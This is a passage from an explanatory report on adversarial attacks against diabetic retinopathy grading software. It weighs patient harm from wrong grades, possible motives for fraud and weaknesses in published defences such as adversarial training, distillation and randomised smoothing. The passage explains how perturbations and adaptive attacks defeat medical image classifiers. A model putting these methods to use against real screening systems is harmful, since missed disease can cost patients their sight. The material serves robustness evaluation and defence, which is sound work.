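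A more realistic search would limit the attacker to maps that a lamp and a curved retina could produce. One possibility is

E(u, v) = a + bu + cv + d(u² + v²)

where u and v are the distances from the centre of the photograph, across and up. The number a sets the overall brightness, b and c make one side brighter than the other, and d brightens or darkens the edge. With ten settings for each of the four numbers, there are 10,000 maps, few enough to try every one on a photograph without using gradients. At 100 gradings a second, this would take under two minutes.

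If one of those maps changed the grade, a tester could identify the exact lighting fault that caused the error and look for it in a clinic's cameras. Measuring the shading that real cameras produce, for instance by photographing an evenly coloured model eye, would then show how common the harmful maps are. Cheng and colleagues hoped their attack would help developers build grading networks that cope better with exposure faults, and this kind of search would show those developers which faults to work on first.

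## How could a wrong grade harm a patient, and who might want one?

If a clinic acts on a wrong grade, a diseased eye may go untreated until the next screening, or a healthy person may see a specialist unnecessarily. Whether anyone corrects the mistake in time depends largely on whether a person also reads the photograph.

### From the grade to treatment

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) describes how the English screening programme works. A primary grader reads two photographs of each eye, and what happens next depends on the worse eye. A more experienced grader rereads every case in which the primary grader found any retinopathy, but only 10% of the rest. Another grader confirms each referral before the patient goes to hospital. Everyone else gets an invitation to the next screening, a year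 or two later.

A false positive therefore gets at least one more reading, while a false negative usually gets none. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using software as the first reader, which would clear low-risk patients without human grading and pass the rest to people. A perturbation that hid disease would then keep the patient's photographs from reaching a human grader, while one that caused a false positive would send them to a grader who would probably overrule it. Where the result goes straight to the patient, as at Mass General Brigham, a false positive can lead directly to a referral.

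A grade that is too high should seldom lead to needless treatment, because the specialist examines the eye again before treating it and can see that it is healthy. A grade that is too low keeps the patient from being offered treatment. Guideline Central's *Diabetic Retinopathy*, a summary of American guidance, recommends injections of drugs that block vessel growth when swelling at the centre of the retina has reduced vision, and mainly laser treatment for proliferative disease.

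### What can happen before the next visit

The best figures for eyes with little or no disease come from London. Olvera-Barrios, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnic disparities in progression rates for sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, followed 137,591 people who did not yet need referral. In the first year, the rate of new referable disease per 100 people was 0.21 for those with no retinopathy, 1.23 for those with mild retinopathy in one eye and 6.04 for those with mild retinopathy in both eyes. Over the first two years, the average yearly rates were 0.44, 2.37 and 9.81. The first-year figures are probably too low, because about half the patients had their next screening just after the one-year mark. Of the new cases, 83% were maculopathy, diabetic damage at the centre of the retina.

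Reading grade 1 (mild retinopathy) as grade 0 (none) can harm a patient. Nearly one in five people with mild retinopathy in both eyes would be expected to develop referable disease within two years, compared with fewer than one in 100 people with none. If a programme allows two years between visits after a clear result, the mistake doubles the wait for someone who needs yearly checks.

For the higher grades, the main danger is that new vessels will grow before the eye is examined again. *Incidence and Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* covers American Indian and Alaska Native patients with no or mild retinopathy. *Prevalence and incidence of diabetic retinopathy (DR) in the UK population* covers 404 people in Gloucestershire who had newly reached the moderate-to-severe stage. Modern Optometry's *The Four Stages of Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range for moderate disease, and *Genotypes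 and Phenotypes* gives a figure for severe disease.

| Stage now | Proliferative within a year | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | American Indian and Alaska Native |
| Mild | 0.9% | American Indian and Alaska Native |
| Moderate to severe | 4.5% | Gloucestershire |
| Moderate | 12% to 27% | Trade-press guidance |
| Severe | 52% | Review article |

These figures conflict. The Gloucestershire group included severe disease, so its rate should be higher than the rate for moderate disease alone, but it is much lower. Its patients had only just reached that stage, and the guidance may rest on studies of patients from decades ago. The 52% is also uncertain, because the article calls it an "increased risk" without making clear what it is comparing.

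There is much less doubt that eyes with higher grades are more likely to get worse. In *Impact of anti-VEGF treatment on development of proliferative diabetic retinopathy*, the hazard of proliferative disease over four years in American eyes was 2.69 times as high with moderate retinopathy as with mild, and 6.51 times as high with severe. *Progression of diabetic retinopathy in a longitudinal real-world study* (Lalwani, Wykoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 11.6% of eyes with moderate-to-severe retinopathy worsened by at least two steps on a finer research scale within two years, compared with 2.7% of all eyes. These rates may be too low, since patients who moved to specialist care dropped out of the data.

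Some eyes go blind even after a diagnosis. HealthDay (2021) reports that 1.3% of 53,535 newly diagnosed eyes that still had good vision became blind over an average of 22 months. Eyes with proliferative disease made up 10.5% of the total and 26.5% of those that went blind, so about 3.2% of proliferative eyes and 1.0% of the others went blind. The risk is presumably higher for an eye that software wrongly clears, because it does not get the treatment that these patients could have had.

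The amount of vision lost because of a delay is harder to measure. In *Prevalence and incidence of visual impairment in patients with proliferative diabetic retinopathy*, a study from India, 65.7% of eyes that started treatment with good vision still had it ten years later. Among eyes that started with poorer vision, 31.7% had good vision at ten years. The researchers describe the second group as diagnosed late, but those eyes already had worse vision when treatment began, so the difference between the groups does not measure the effect of delay alone.

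### The cost of a false alarm

False alarms can outnumber real cases even when the software is fairly accurate, because most people at a screening have no referable disease. *Ocular biomarkers* describes a test in which an approved device graded 193 photographs and flagged 17, including both of the photographs with referable disease. The other 15 alerts were false alarms, although they came from only about 8% of the photographs without referable disease.

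A patient who is referred needlessly has to travel to a specialist, may lose a day's pay, and worries until the specialist gives the all-clear. The referral also takes an appointment that someone with disease could have used. Among 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have referable disease, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 90 appointments. An attack that made a tenth of the 9,000 healthy people look diseased would add 900, about as many as the genuine referrals, and could delay treatment for patients who were correctly referred.

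A second test can prevent some of these referrals. HealthDay's *AI OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports a randomised trial in 276 patients with suspected swelling at the centre of the retina. Adding software that reads cross-sectional scans was no worse than standard practice and could reduce unnecessary referrals. Perturbing the fundus photograph would not affect the scan, which is taken by a separate instrument.

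### Why the attack success rate hides the harm

An attack success rate counts all wrong grades alike. Quadratic-weighted kappa reflects harm better, but still not closely. The last column of the table below uses Singapore's referral rules.

| True grade | Returned grade | Kappa weight | What changes for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Nothing: next visit in a year either way |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 | No referral for at least a year |
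| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | Referral within three months instead of a week |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Proliferative disease untreated for a year |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | An urgent referral for nothing |

Kappa gives the same weight to reading grade 1 as 0 and reading grade 2 as 1, although only the second error makes the patient miss a referral. It also gives the same weight to missing proliferative disease and reporting it when it is absent. Researchers who want to show the harm from an attack should publish the full table of true and predicted grades, so that clinics can count how many patients would miss a referral.

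The harm also barely shows in overall accuracy. Among the same 10,000 people, 10% of whom have referable disease, a network with a sensitivity of 87% misses 130 cases. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, it misses 400, leaving 270 more patients without a referral. Provided its specificity stays at 90%, its accuracy falls only from 89.7% to 87.0%.

### What patients gain from automated grading

The risk of wrong grades must be weighed against how well the software works when nobody interferes. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on photographs from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grades. No maker had trained its system on these photographs. Makers could decline to take part, and some may have done so because they feared poor results.

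The systems' sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the English standard for human graders is above 85%. Their sensitivity for proliferative disease ranged from 95.8% to 99.5%, so each system missed between about 10 and 83 of 1,978 such visits. Primary graders failed to notice any retinopathy in about 32 of these visits, though the comparison favours them because the final grade was often based on their reading. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits with no retinopathy. In the proposed arrangement, those false alarms would take up human graders' time, not hospital appointments.

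Photographs that people could not read were a bigger problem. Remidio, a Bengaluru company, advertises 87% sensitivity for its software, but the figure falls to 80.3% when visits that human graders judged ungradable are included. Combining the two percentages with the number of visits shows that the software flagged only about half of roughly 5,600 ungradable visits and gave the rest an all-clear. By the same calculation, the share flagged by the eight systems ranged from about 36% to 96%. A patient with a cataract or a badly lit photograph could therefore get an all-clear from photographs that a person could not see well enough to grade.

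Most of the cases the systems missed without an attack were mild. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good vision, each system missed only between five and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. A deliberate attack could make a system miss severe cases too. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack made the network misclassify every test photograph, including those of eyes with the most severe disease.

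An eye chart test gives some protection, because altering a photograph can't change its result. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged everyone with reduced vision, the lowest sensitivity among the systems rose from 83.7% to 87%. But about 77% of visits with referable disease were by people with good vision, and this rule would miss all of them if an attack hid the disease in their photographs.

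Automated grading can also speed up care in places with few specialists. *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, from the International Centre for Eye Health in London, describes a randomised trial of 2,378 people in Tanzania, published in 2026. Half got a grade from software and face-to-face counselling on the spot. The others got a phone call after a health worker had graded their photographs, which typically takes two to four weeks, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Of the people with referable disease, 35.9% in the software group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Those who went did so after an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the other.

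*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a similar result from an earlier trial in Rwanda, where 51.5% of patients took up an immediate referral and 39.6% took up a delayed one. Both trials measured attendance, not vision, and the immediate counselling may explain much of the gain. Still, the Tanzanian result can be used to estimate roughly how much error would cancel the benefit. If attendance depends on the software flagging the patient, the software would have to miss about half the patients it now catches before attendance fell to the other group's 18.2%. A fall in sensitivity from 87% to 60% would reduce attendance from 35.9% to about 25%. Refusing to use automated grading because it might fail can therefore harm patients more than a moderate failure would.

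### Who might want a wrong grade?

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues described several hypothetical motives. They were considering American health care, where one estimate put the cost of fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion.

Finlayson and colleagues' main example is inflated billing. Insurers may come to demand that software confirm a diagnosis before they pay, and a clinic that earns money from each procedure could then alter photographs until the software agreed. They cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Conversely, an insurer required to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed retinopathy could alter mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualified. A drug company could also shift the grades in a clinical trial to make its treatment look effective. A blackmailer or a resentful employee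 might want to disrupt a screening service regardless of which grades came out, though Finlayson and colleagues don't list sabotage as a motive.

The insurance example is weak for retinopathy, because surgeons rely on their own examination before operating, and an eye with mild disease would not need surgery anyway. The billing example also doesn't fit current practice well. Under the American billing code for automated grading, a clinic is paid for the test whatever the result, so it would gain from a false positive only through follow-up appointments and procedures. The trial example is more convincing, because a small shift in grades could be worth a great deal to the company, which may handle the photographs before anyone grades them.

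But someone who can alter a photograph usually has easier ways to cheat. A dishonest clinic could submit another patient's photograph, enter a false grade in the record or bill for an examination that never took place. An insurer that ran the grading software could raise the threshold for a positive result. A clinic that wanted more referrals could take photographs too poor to grade, because English rules require further review of such cases.

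Finlayson and colleagues partly answer this. Retinal photographs are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a substitution by comparing each new photograph with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed photograph would pass because it still shows the right person's eye. A cheat could also choose borderline eyes, on which experts disagree, so that even a careful second reading would prove little. This answer applies only where someone already checks identities, and it doesn't address false records or altered thresholds. Adversarial perturbations make sense mainly for someone who can alter photographs but not the software or the records, and who expects an audit of the photographs. Few people are in that position today, but more would be if payments or drug approvals came to depend on automated grades.

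### Accidents and attacks compared

The published attacks described earlier took place in laboratories. They show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone will try, whereas accidental faults happen every day.

| | Accidental fault | Deliberate perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Routine | Depends on motive and access; the experiments give no rate |
| Scale | One patient, or everyone photographed with a faulty camera | One patient, or every clinic that shares the affected software |
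| Disease hidden | Mostly faint lesions, unless the fault is severe | Potentially any grade |
| What a person sees | The fault, but perhaps not the lesions | Often no fault, but the lesions are still visible |

In the earlier example of a programme that screens 10,000 people a year, a network with 87% sensitivity misses 130 patients with referable disease a year without any attack. An attack that hid all referable disease for a full year would add 870 misses, so one such attack about every seven years would cause as many misses as ordinary errors do. If staff stopped the attack after a month, it would add only about 73.

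Staff would probably notice such an attack quickly, because genuine referrals would stop. A cautious attacker would hide only some of the cases. If sensitivity fell to 60% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, the number of flagged patients would fall from 1,770 to 1,500 a year, and a clinic might attribute the drop to chance or a change in its patients. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that hospitals are slow to update their software, so a weakness could remain unfixed for years after its discovery.

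A human reader helps more against faint noise than against bad exposure. If noise changes pixels by only a few brightness levels, a person can still see a haemorrhage and correct the grade without suspecting an attack. In a very dark photograph, the haemorrhage may be invisible to everyone, and the only remedy is to retake it. In either case, the error goes uncorrected if the software clears the photograph and nobody looks at it.

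## Does training on perturbed images make grading robust?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed photographs labelled with the correct grades, makes grading networks much harder to fool. It also makes them worse at grading ordinary photographs. In one experiment on EyePACS, the network missed about twice as many diseased eyes after adversarial training. Some studies report defences that keep at least 90% accuracy under attack, but their tests are too weak to support those figures.

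### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the smallest average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each photograph:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ]

θ is the network's weights, and the other symbols are the same as in the attack formula. The part in brackets is an attack, and the minimisation around it is training. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this form.

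Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the software alternates between the two parts. For each small batch of photographs, it runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed photographs, using the original grades as the correct answers. It computes new perturbations against the updated weights for the next batch, because a network trained on a fixed stock of perturbed photographs could learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others.

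A popular variant called TRADES also keeps the clean photograph in the loss:

loss = ℓ(h(x), y) + β · KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′))

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the network's probabilities change between the clean photograph x and the perturbed one x′. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy, and with β = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The attack makes training slower. Each PGD step takes about as much work as one ordinary training step, so ten steps and the weight adjustment should take about 11 times as long. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) puts the added computation at roughly tenfold. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one pass through 960 fundus photographs took 53.5 to 62.0 seconds with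 several variants, compared with 16.2 seconds for ordinary training. This ratio is probably lower because loading the photographs takes the same time either way. Only training is slower, and the finished network grades as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

### What it costs on ordinary photographs

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, trained two ResNet-50 networks to tell healthy eyes from eyes at grade 2 or worse, one in the ordinary way and one with TRADES. They used EyePACS photographs 224 pixels wide, after removing those of poor quality and all those at grade 1. They limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each value:

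√[Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²] ≤ ε

The limit on perturbation size was 0.25 in training and 0.1 in the test, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.1 allows an attacker to change a single value by 25 brightness levels, or about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level each. The attack was an improved version of PGD with 100 steps and nine fresh starts. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

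| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean balanced accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 85.8% | 15.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 78.4% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Average of the two | 89.7% | 85.2% | 19.4% |

About 80% of the photographs showed healthy eyes, so a program that called every eye healthy would be slightly more accurate than the adversarially trained network. If the test set had the same proportions as the whole collection, the two accuracy figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 80% to 60% and specificity from about 92% to 83%.

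Without any attack, the ordinary network would then miss about 200 of every 1,000 patients with referable disease, and the adversarially trained one would miss about 400. Even if adversarial training stopped every attack, it would reduce the total number of misses only if attacks hid all referable disease for the whole year in more than one year out of four.

The adversarially trained network also did worse on Messidor, a public set of 1,200 fundus photographs that neither network had trained on. It was right on 66.1% of them, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network.

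The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the two networks' probabilities to try to combine clean accuracy with robustness. The average restores clean accuracy but keeps hardly any of the robustness. For example, if an attack reduces the ordinary network's probability for the right answer to 1% while the adversarially trained network still gives it 90%, the average is 45.5%, so the combined answer is wrong. Boreiko and colleagues built the average to get clearer maps of what the network responds to, and it did help with that.

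Dong and colleagues compared five kinds of adversarial training on Messidor, which uses four grades. They trained a ResNet-18 on 960 photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested it on the other 240. The table gives accuracy over the four grades. The attack is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
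| PGD | 46.7% | 45.8% | 35.0% | 28.3% |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 40.8% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| MART (more weight on photographs the network gets wrong) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| MPAdvT (limit and number of steps vary at random) | 47.3% | 46.1% | 36.2% | 29.8% |
| HAT (designed to lose less clean accuracy) | 46.7% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

The ordinary network here was right on only half the photographs, so it had little accuracy to lose, which makes the drop of three to eight percentage points look small. By comparison, Xu and colleagues' ordinary network reached 89.0% accuracy on Messidor.

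A network can also look robust because it has stopped responding to the photograph. MART had the highest accuracy at 8/255 both in the table and in a simpler task with only two possible answers. In the two-answer task, it scored 55.0% on clean photographs and 49.2% under attack. A program that gave the same answer for every photograph could score at least 50% on both, because one of the two answers must be right at least half the time. Choosing a defence by robust accuracy alone may therefore lead to a network that detects very little.

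In the same comparison, the much larger Wide-ResNet did better after PGD training than the small MobileNetV2. Wide-ResNet scored 57.9% on clean photographs and 41.5% on photographs perturbed at 8/255, while MobileNetV2 scored 44.9% and 24.2%. This is evidence against Ma and colleagues' suggestion that medical networks are vulnerable because they are too large, at least when training includes perturbed photographs.

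Adversarial training also gave good protection against transferred noise. Dong and colleagues computed PGD noise of 8/255 on a MobileNetV2 and applied it to the ResNet-18. The ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 50.0% to 18.7%, while the PGD-trained one fell only from 46.7% to 44.6%. This may be the most useful result in practice, since outside attackers mostly depend on transfer. An attacker could respond by adversarially training the surrogate too, making it more like the target.

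Mouton and colleagues measured this trade-off most recently, though none of their five sets of biomedical images contains fundus photographs. They trained networks with TRADES on images only 32 pixels wide, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Under AutoAttack at the same limit, these networks had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while normally trained networks fell to almost zero. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On retinal OCT scans, the set closest to fundus photography, it lowered balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 72.6% on clean scans, and the adversarially trained network reached 59.0% under attack.

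On four of the five sets, the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones when the images had artificial faults such as blur, noise and lost contrast. On OCT scans with these faults, their balanced accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary networks. Grading a blurred copy of a familiar image is a different problem from grading a new collection of photographs, so this does not necessarily contradict Boreiko and colleagues' result on Messidor. Mouton and colleagues did not include such faults in the ordinary networks' training, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

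### Would mild disease suffer first?

Mouton and colleagues also investigated why accuracy falls. They took each training image that a network had classified correctly, picked another diagnosis at random, perturbed the image until the network returned that diagnosis, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, these images look ordinary but have the wrong labels. Yet a second network trained only on them correctly classified 59.2% of clean tissue slides, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The faint patterns added by the perturbations must therefore carry real information about the diagnosis. Networks learn to use these patterns in ordinary training, but adversarial training discourages them from doing so because an attacker can easily reverse the patterns.

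In diabetic retinopathy, some of the faint patterns may be signs of the disease. The following argument is an inference from pixel values, not an experimental finding.

In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 30 µm microaneurysm darkens its pixel by about eight brightness steps. Suppose photograph A has this dot, with a value of 112 in surroundings at 120, and its correct grade is 1. Photograph B is identical except that the dot is missing, so the pixel is at 120 and the correct grade is 0. Photograph C is also identical except that the pixel is at 116. If a perturbation can change each pixel by up to four steps, C is an allowed perturbation of both A and B. Adversarial training therefore requires the network to grade C as both 1 and 0, which is impossible. More dots of the same faintness don't help, because an attacker can half-erase them all at once.

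If the network has to be wrong about one of the two, the average loss is usually smaller when it favours the more common grade. In the EyePACS training set, grade 0 is about ten times as common as grade 1. Unless the developer gives the rarer grade extra weight, the network will probably call eyes with such faint dots healthy.

The simple network that multiplies each pixel value by a weight gives the same threshold. Let dᵢ be the average difference between diseased and healthy eyes at pixel value i. If each weight has the same sign as dᵢ, the average gap between the two groups' scores is Σ|wᵢ||dᵢ|. An attacker can lower every diseased eye's score by ε Σ|wᵢ| and raise every healthy eye's score by the same amount, which leaves a gap of

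Σ |wᵢ| (|dᵢ| − 2ε)

Any pixel value that differs by less than 2ε now makes the gap smaller, so training should push its weight towards zero. If the limit ε is four steps, a difference of eight steps adds nothing to the gap. A haemorrhage that fills several pixels and is 40 steps darker than its surroundings would still be useful at any limit below 20 steps.

The problem should be less severe at higher resolution. At 512 pixels across, each pixel covers about 24 µm, so the same dot darkens its darkest pixel by 12 to 39 steps, depending on where it falls on the pixel grid. Increasing local contrast before grading would also help, provided the attacker has to alter the photograph before that step. Many grade 1 eyes also have larger or darker microaneurysms than the one in this example.

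Boreiko and colleagues removed all the grade 1 photographs, so their results cannot test the prediction. The limit they set on perturbations in training would have allowed an attacker to erase about 21 of these faint dots completely, before their software enhanced the contrast. But the results suggest that the damage extends beyond mild disease. About 79% of their diseased eyes were at grade 2. If the adversarially trained network caught every eye at grades 3 and 4, its sensitivity of roughly 60% means it caught only about half the eyes at grade 2. On the same assumption, the ordinary network caught about three-quarters.

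Boreiko and colleagues also compared maps of the image areas that influenced each network with lesions marked by hand. With the same mapping method, the overlap was 0.15 for the adversarially trained network and 0.09 for the ordinary one, where 1 is a perfect match. The adversarially trained network seems to have relied more on visible lesions, but the measure combines microaneurysms with haemorrhages and exudates, so the network could still have ignored the smallest lesions.

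A direct test would be to train the same network with limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, at 224 and 512 pixels, and compare the sensitivity for each grade at the same specificity. If the argument is right, sensitivity for grade 1 should fall sharply at 224 pixels by the time the limit reaches about four steps, and fall less at 512.

### How hard did the attackers try?

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. If an attack fails to change a grade, a better one may still succeed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

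Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make such tests harder to pass by accident. It runs four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. A photograph counts as correctly graded only if the network still grades it correctly under all four attacks.

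Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attack is used. In Dong and colleagues' tests, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the network trained with HAT graded 13.3% of photographs correctly under FGSM, 11.3% under PGD and only 1.7% under AutoAttack.

Some of their figures also suggest that the attacks were weak. On the ordinary two-answer network at 1/255, PGD left 21.3% of answers correct, but Square Attack left only 13.3%, even though it could not use the network's weights. PGD probably did badly because its step was as large as the limit, so it could only make coarse adjustments. On the ordinary four-grade network, accuracy under FGSM rose from 9.2% at 4/255 to 20.4% at 8/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise when the limit is loosened, because all the smaller perturbations are still allowed. The rise under FGSM also supports the earlier explanation of why FGSM did so poorly with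 Cheng and colleagues' limit of 32 steps.

However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and some defences interfere with it without making the network more robust. Dong and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for the defence being tested.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences, such as defensive distillation, make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the network just as vulnerable. *Analysis of the Impact of White Box Adversarial Attacks in ResNet* tested defensive distillation and adversarial training on photographs of diabetic retinopathy.

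The developer first trains a network with its scores divided by a "temperature" T before the softmax, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the developer sets T back to 1, which makes the differences between the scores entering the softmax T times as large. If T is 20 and the second network gave the right one of two answers a probability of 90% in training, its two undivided scores are about 44 apart, and at a temperature of 1 the wrong answer has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the right answer's probability then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss to zero, so FGSM leaves the photograph unchanged.

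But changing the temperature does not change which score is highest, so the same photographs would still fool the network. An attacker can divide the scores by 20 again, or use Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compares the scores directly. The study used FGSM and two versions of L-BFGS-B, an older method that searches for a small harmful change. These attacks can all fail when the loss gradient vanishes, so they cannot show that distillation works. Dong and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which distillation beat adversarial training, but that comparison used only FGSM.

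*Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* reports the highest figure, 99.9%. Its defence combines features from a deep network with three sets of hand-designed features. One set, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its neighbours and records a 1 for each brighter neighbour and a 0 for each of the others. The gradient of this comparison is zero almost everywhere, because a very small change in brightness usually leaves the result the same. The feature is still very sensitive, because neighbouring pixels in a plain area of retina may have values of 120 and 121, and changing each by one step can reverse the comparison. An adaptive attacker would replace the comparison with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, or use a method that needs no gradient.

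### Defences tested against random or outdated perturbations

The speckle noise in the same study is also a weak attack for its size, because the software generates it at random instead of calculating which changes would cause an error. With the default setting given in the study, a pixel with a value of 120 typically changes by about 85.

The researchers also used FGSM and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between answers. Without a defence, the network correctly graded none of the FGSM or DeepFool images and 10% of the speckled ones. After training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, it correctly graded 92% of a similar mixture. But the researchers seem to have computed the perturbed images using the original network and attacked the retrained network with images from the same pool.

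The data also give reason to doubt the 99.9% figure. The researchers started with 1,000 photographs of mild, moderate and severe disease, with no healthy eyes, and made 6,497 images by flipping and rotating them. The results behind that figure cover 6,643 images, more than the whole collection, so they can't come from a small set of photographs kept for testing. Even if the researchers tested on each part of the collection in turn, copies of the same photograph could have been in both the training and the test images, so the figure may mostly measure how well the software recognises eyes from its training images.

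Mukherjee and colleagues used a stronger attack but probably had a similar timing problem. After attacking seven networks with universal perturbations, they trained each network further on photographs carrying the pattern made for it. Average kappa against a network's own pattern rose from 0.28 to 0.81, and against the other networks' patterns from 0.34 to 0.74. When all seven networks voted, kappa was between 0.65 and 0.86 depending on the pattern, and the loss on clean photographs was not statistically significant.

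The improvement against unfamiliar patterns is evidence that the training did more than teach each network to recognise one pattern. But EfficientNet-B0 did not improve against ResNet-18's pattern, with a kappa of 0.18 both before and after the extra training. More importantly, Mukherjee and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained networks with patterns computed before retraining, whereas an attacker with the new weights would compute a new pattern. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (2020), a study of chest X-rays, accounted for this. It trained a network on ten universal perturbations, computed a new one against the retrained network, measured its effect, and repeated the cycle five times.

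### Defences tested with too few steps or with randomness in the way

Xu and colleagues tested their Messidor networks with PGD, but used only four steps. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary Inception-v3 from 89.0% to 0%. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 25.0% and MPAdvT raised it to 31.1%. Another of their methods, which gives more weight to photographs the network gets wrong, raised it to 34.0%. A longer attack might lower all three figures. In Dong and colleagues' independent test with AutoAttack, MPAdvT was only 1.2 percentage points ahead of ordinary PGD training at the same limit, or about three of the 240 photographs.

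Another of Xu and colleagues' results suggests that MPAdvT may have caused a more basic failure, in which the network gives every photograph the same grade. They applied 14 kinds of non-adversarial change, including brightness, blur, rotation and artificial snow, in small steps. The ordinary network's grade changed between neighbouring steps 12.4% of the time, but after MPAdvT this fell to 0.0%. The retrained network could be exceptionally stable, but one that gave every photograph the same grade would produce the same result. With four grades, always giving the most common one would be right at least 25% of the time, so the accuracies under attack do not rule this out. The retrained network's accuracy on clean photographs, or a table of its grades, would settle the question.

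Dai, Qian and colleagues report much better figures in *Improving adversarial robustness of medical imaging systems via adding global attention noise* (2023). Their method, GATN, adds noise to the image and to the network's inner layers, guided by the areas the network responds to most. On fundus photographs, its robust accuracy was 90.17% under PGD and 87.83% under AutoAttack.

These headline figures come without a perturbation limit or a clean accuracy. The limit can change the score substantially. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the PGD-trained network scored 45.8% at a limit of 1/255 and 28.3% at 8/255.

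Randomness in the network can also weaken the attack used to test it. If the network draws new noise each time it grades a photograph, the gradient also changes each time, and an attack that uses one draw per step partly follows the noise. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws cuts the random part to about a tenth and gives the attacker a much better direction. On chest X-rays, GATN's accuracy was 86.66% under PGD but 87.70% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does at the same limit. The difference is only about one percentage point and might be chance, but it is reason to repeat the test with averaged gradients and a stated limit, and to grade each attacked photograph many times.

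### Can anyone prove that a grade is safe?

A stronger attack can always overturn a good result in these tests. A certificate avoids this, because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer. One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, grades them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a total size below

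R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. Dong and colleagues describe a related system, MedRDF, which adds noise to copies of an X-ray or skin photograph, removes it with a denoising program and lets the copies vote.

Faint lesions make this difficult for retinopathy. At 224 × 224 pixels, changing all 150,528 values by one brightness step produces a perturbation of total size 1.52. Certifying a grade against that with p = 0.99 would require σ = 0.65, or about 167 brightness steps. Noise that strong would hide a microaneurysm that darkens its pixel by eight steps. With noise of only eight steps, the certificate would cover perturbations up to a total size of 0.07, equivalent to changing a single pixel value by about 19 steps.

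## What keeps grading accurate under poor exposure and across cameras?

A clinic can retake a bad photograph or refuse to grade it. Software can even out the lighting or try to restore lost detail, and a developer can train the network on more varied photographs. The best evidence supports widening the pupil before retaking a photograph and training the network on photographs from the kind of camera it will be used with. Lighting correction did not improve grading in a test on 42,670 EyePACS photographs, and the main results on restoration come from tasks other than grading.

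### Retaking the photograph

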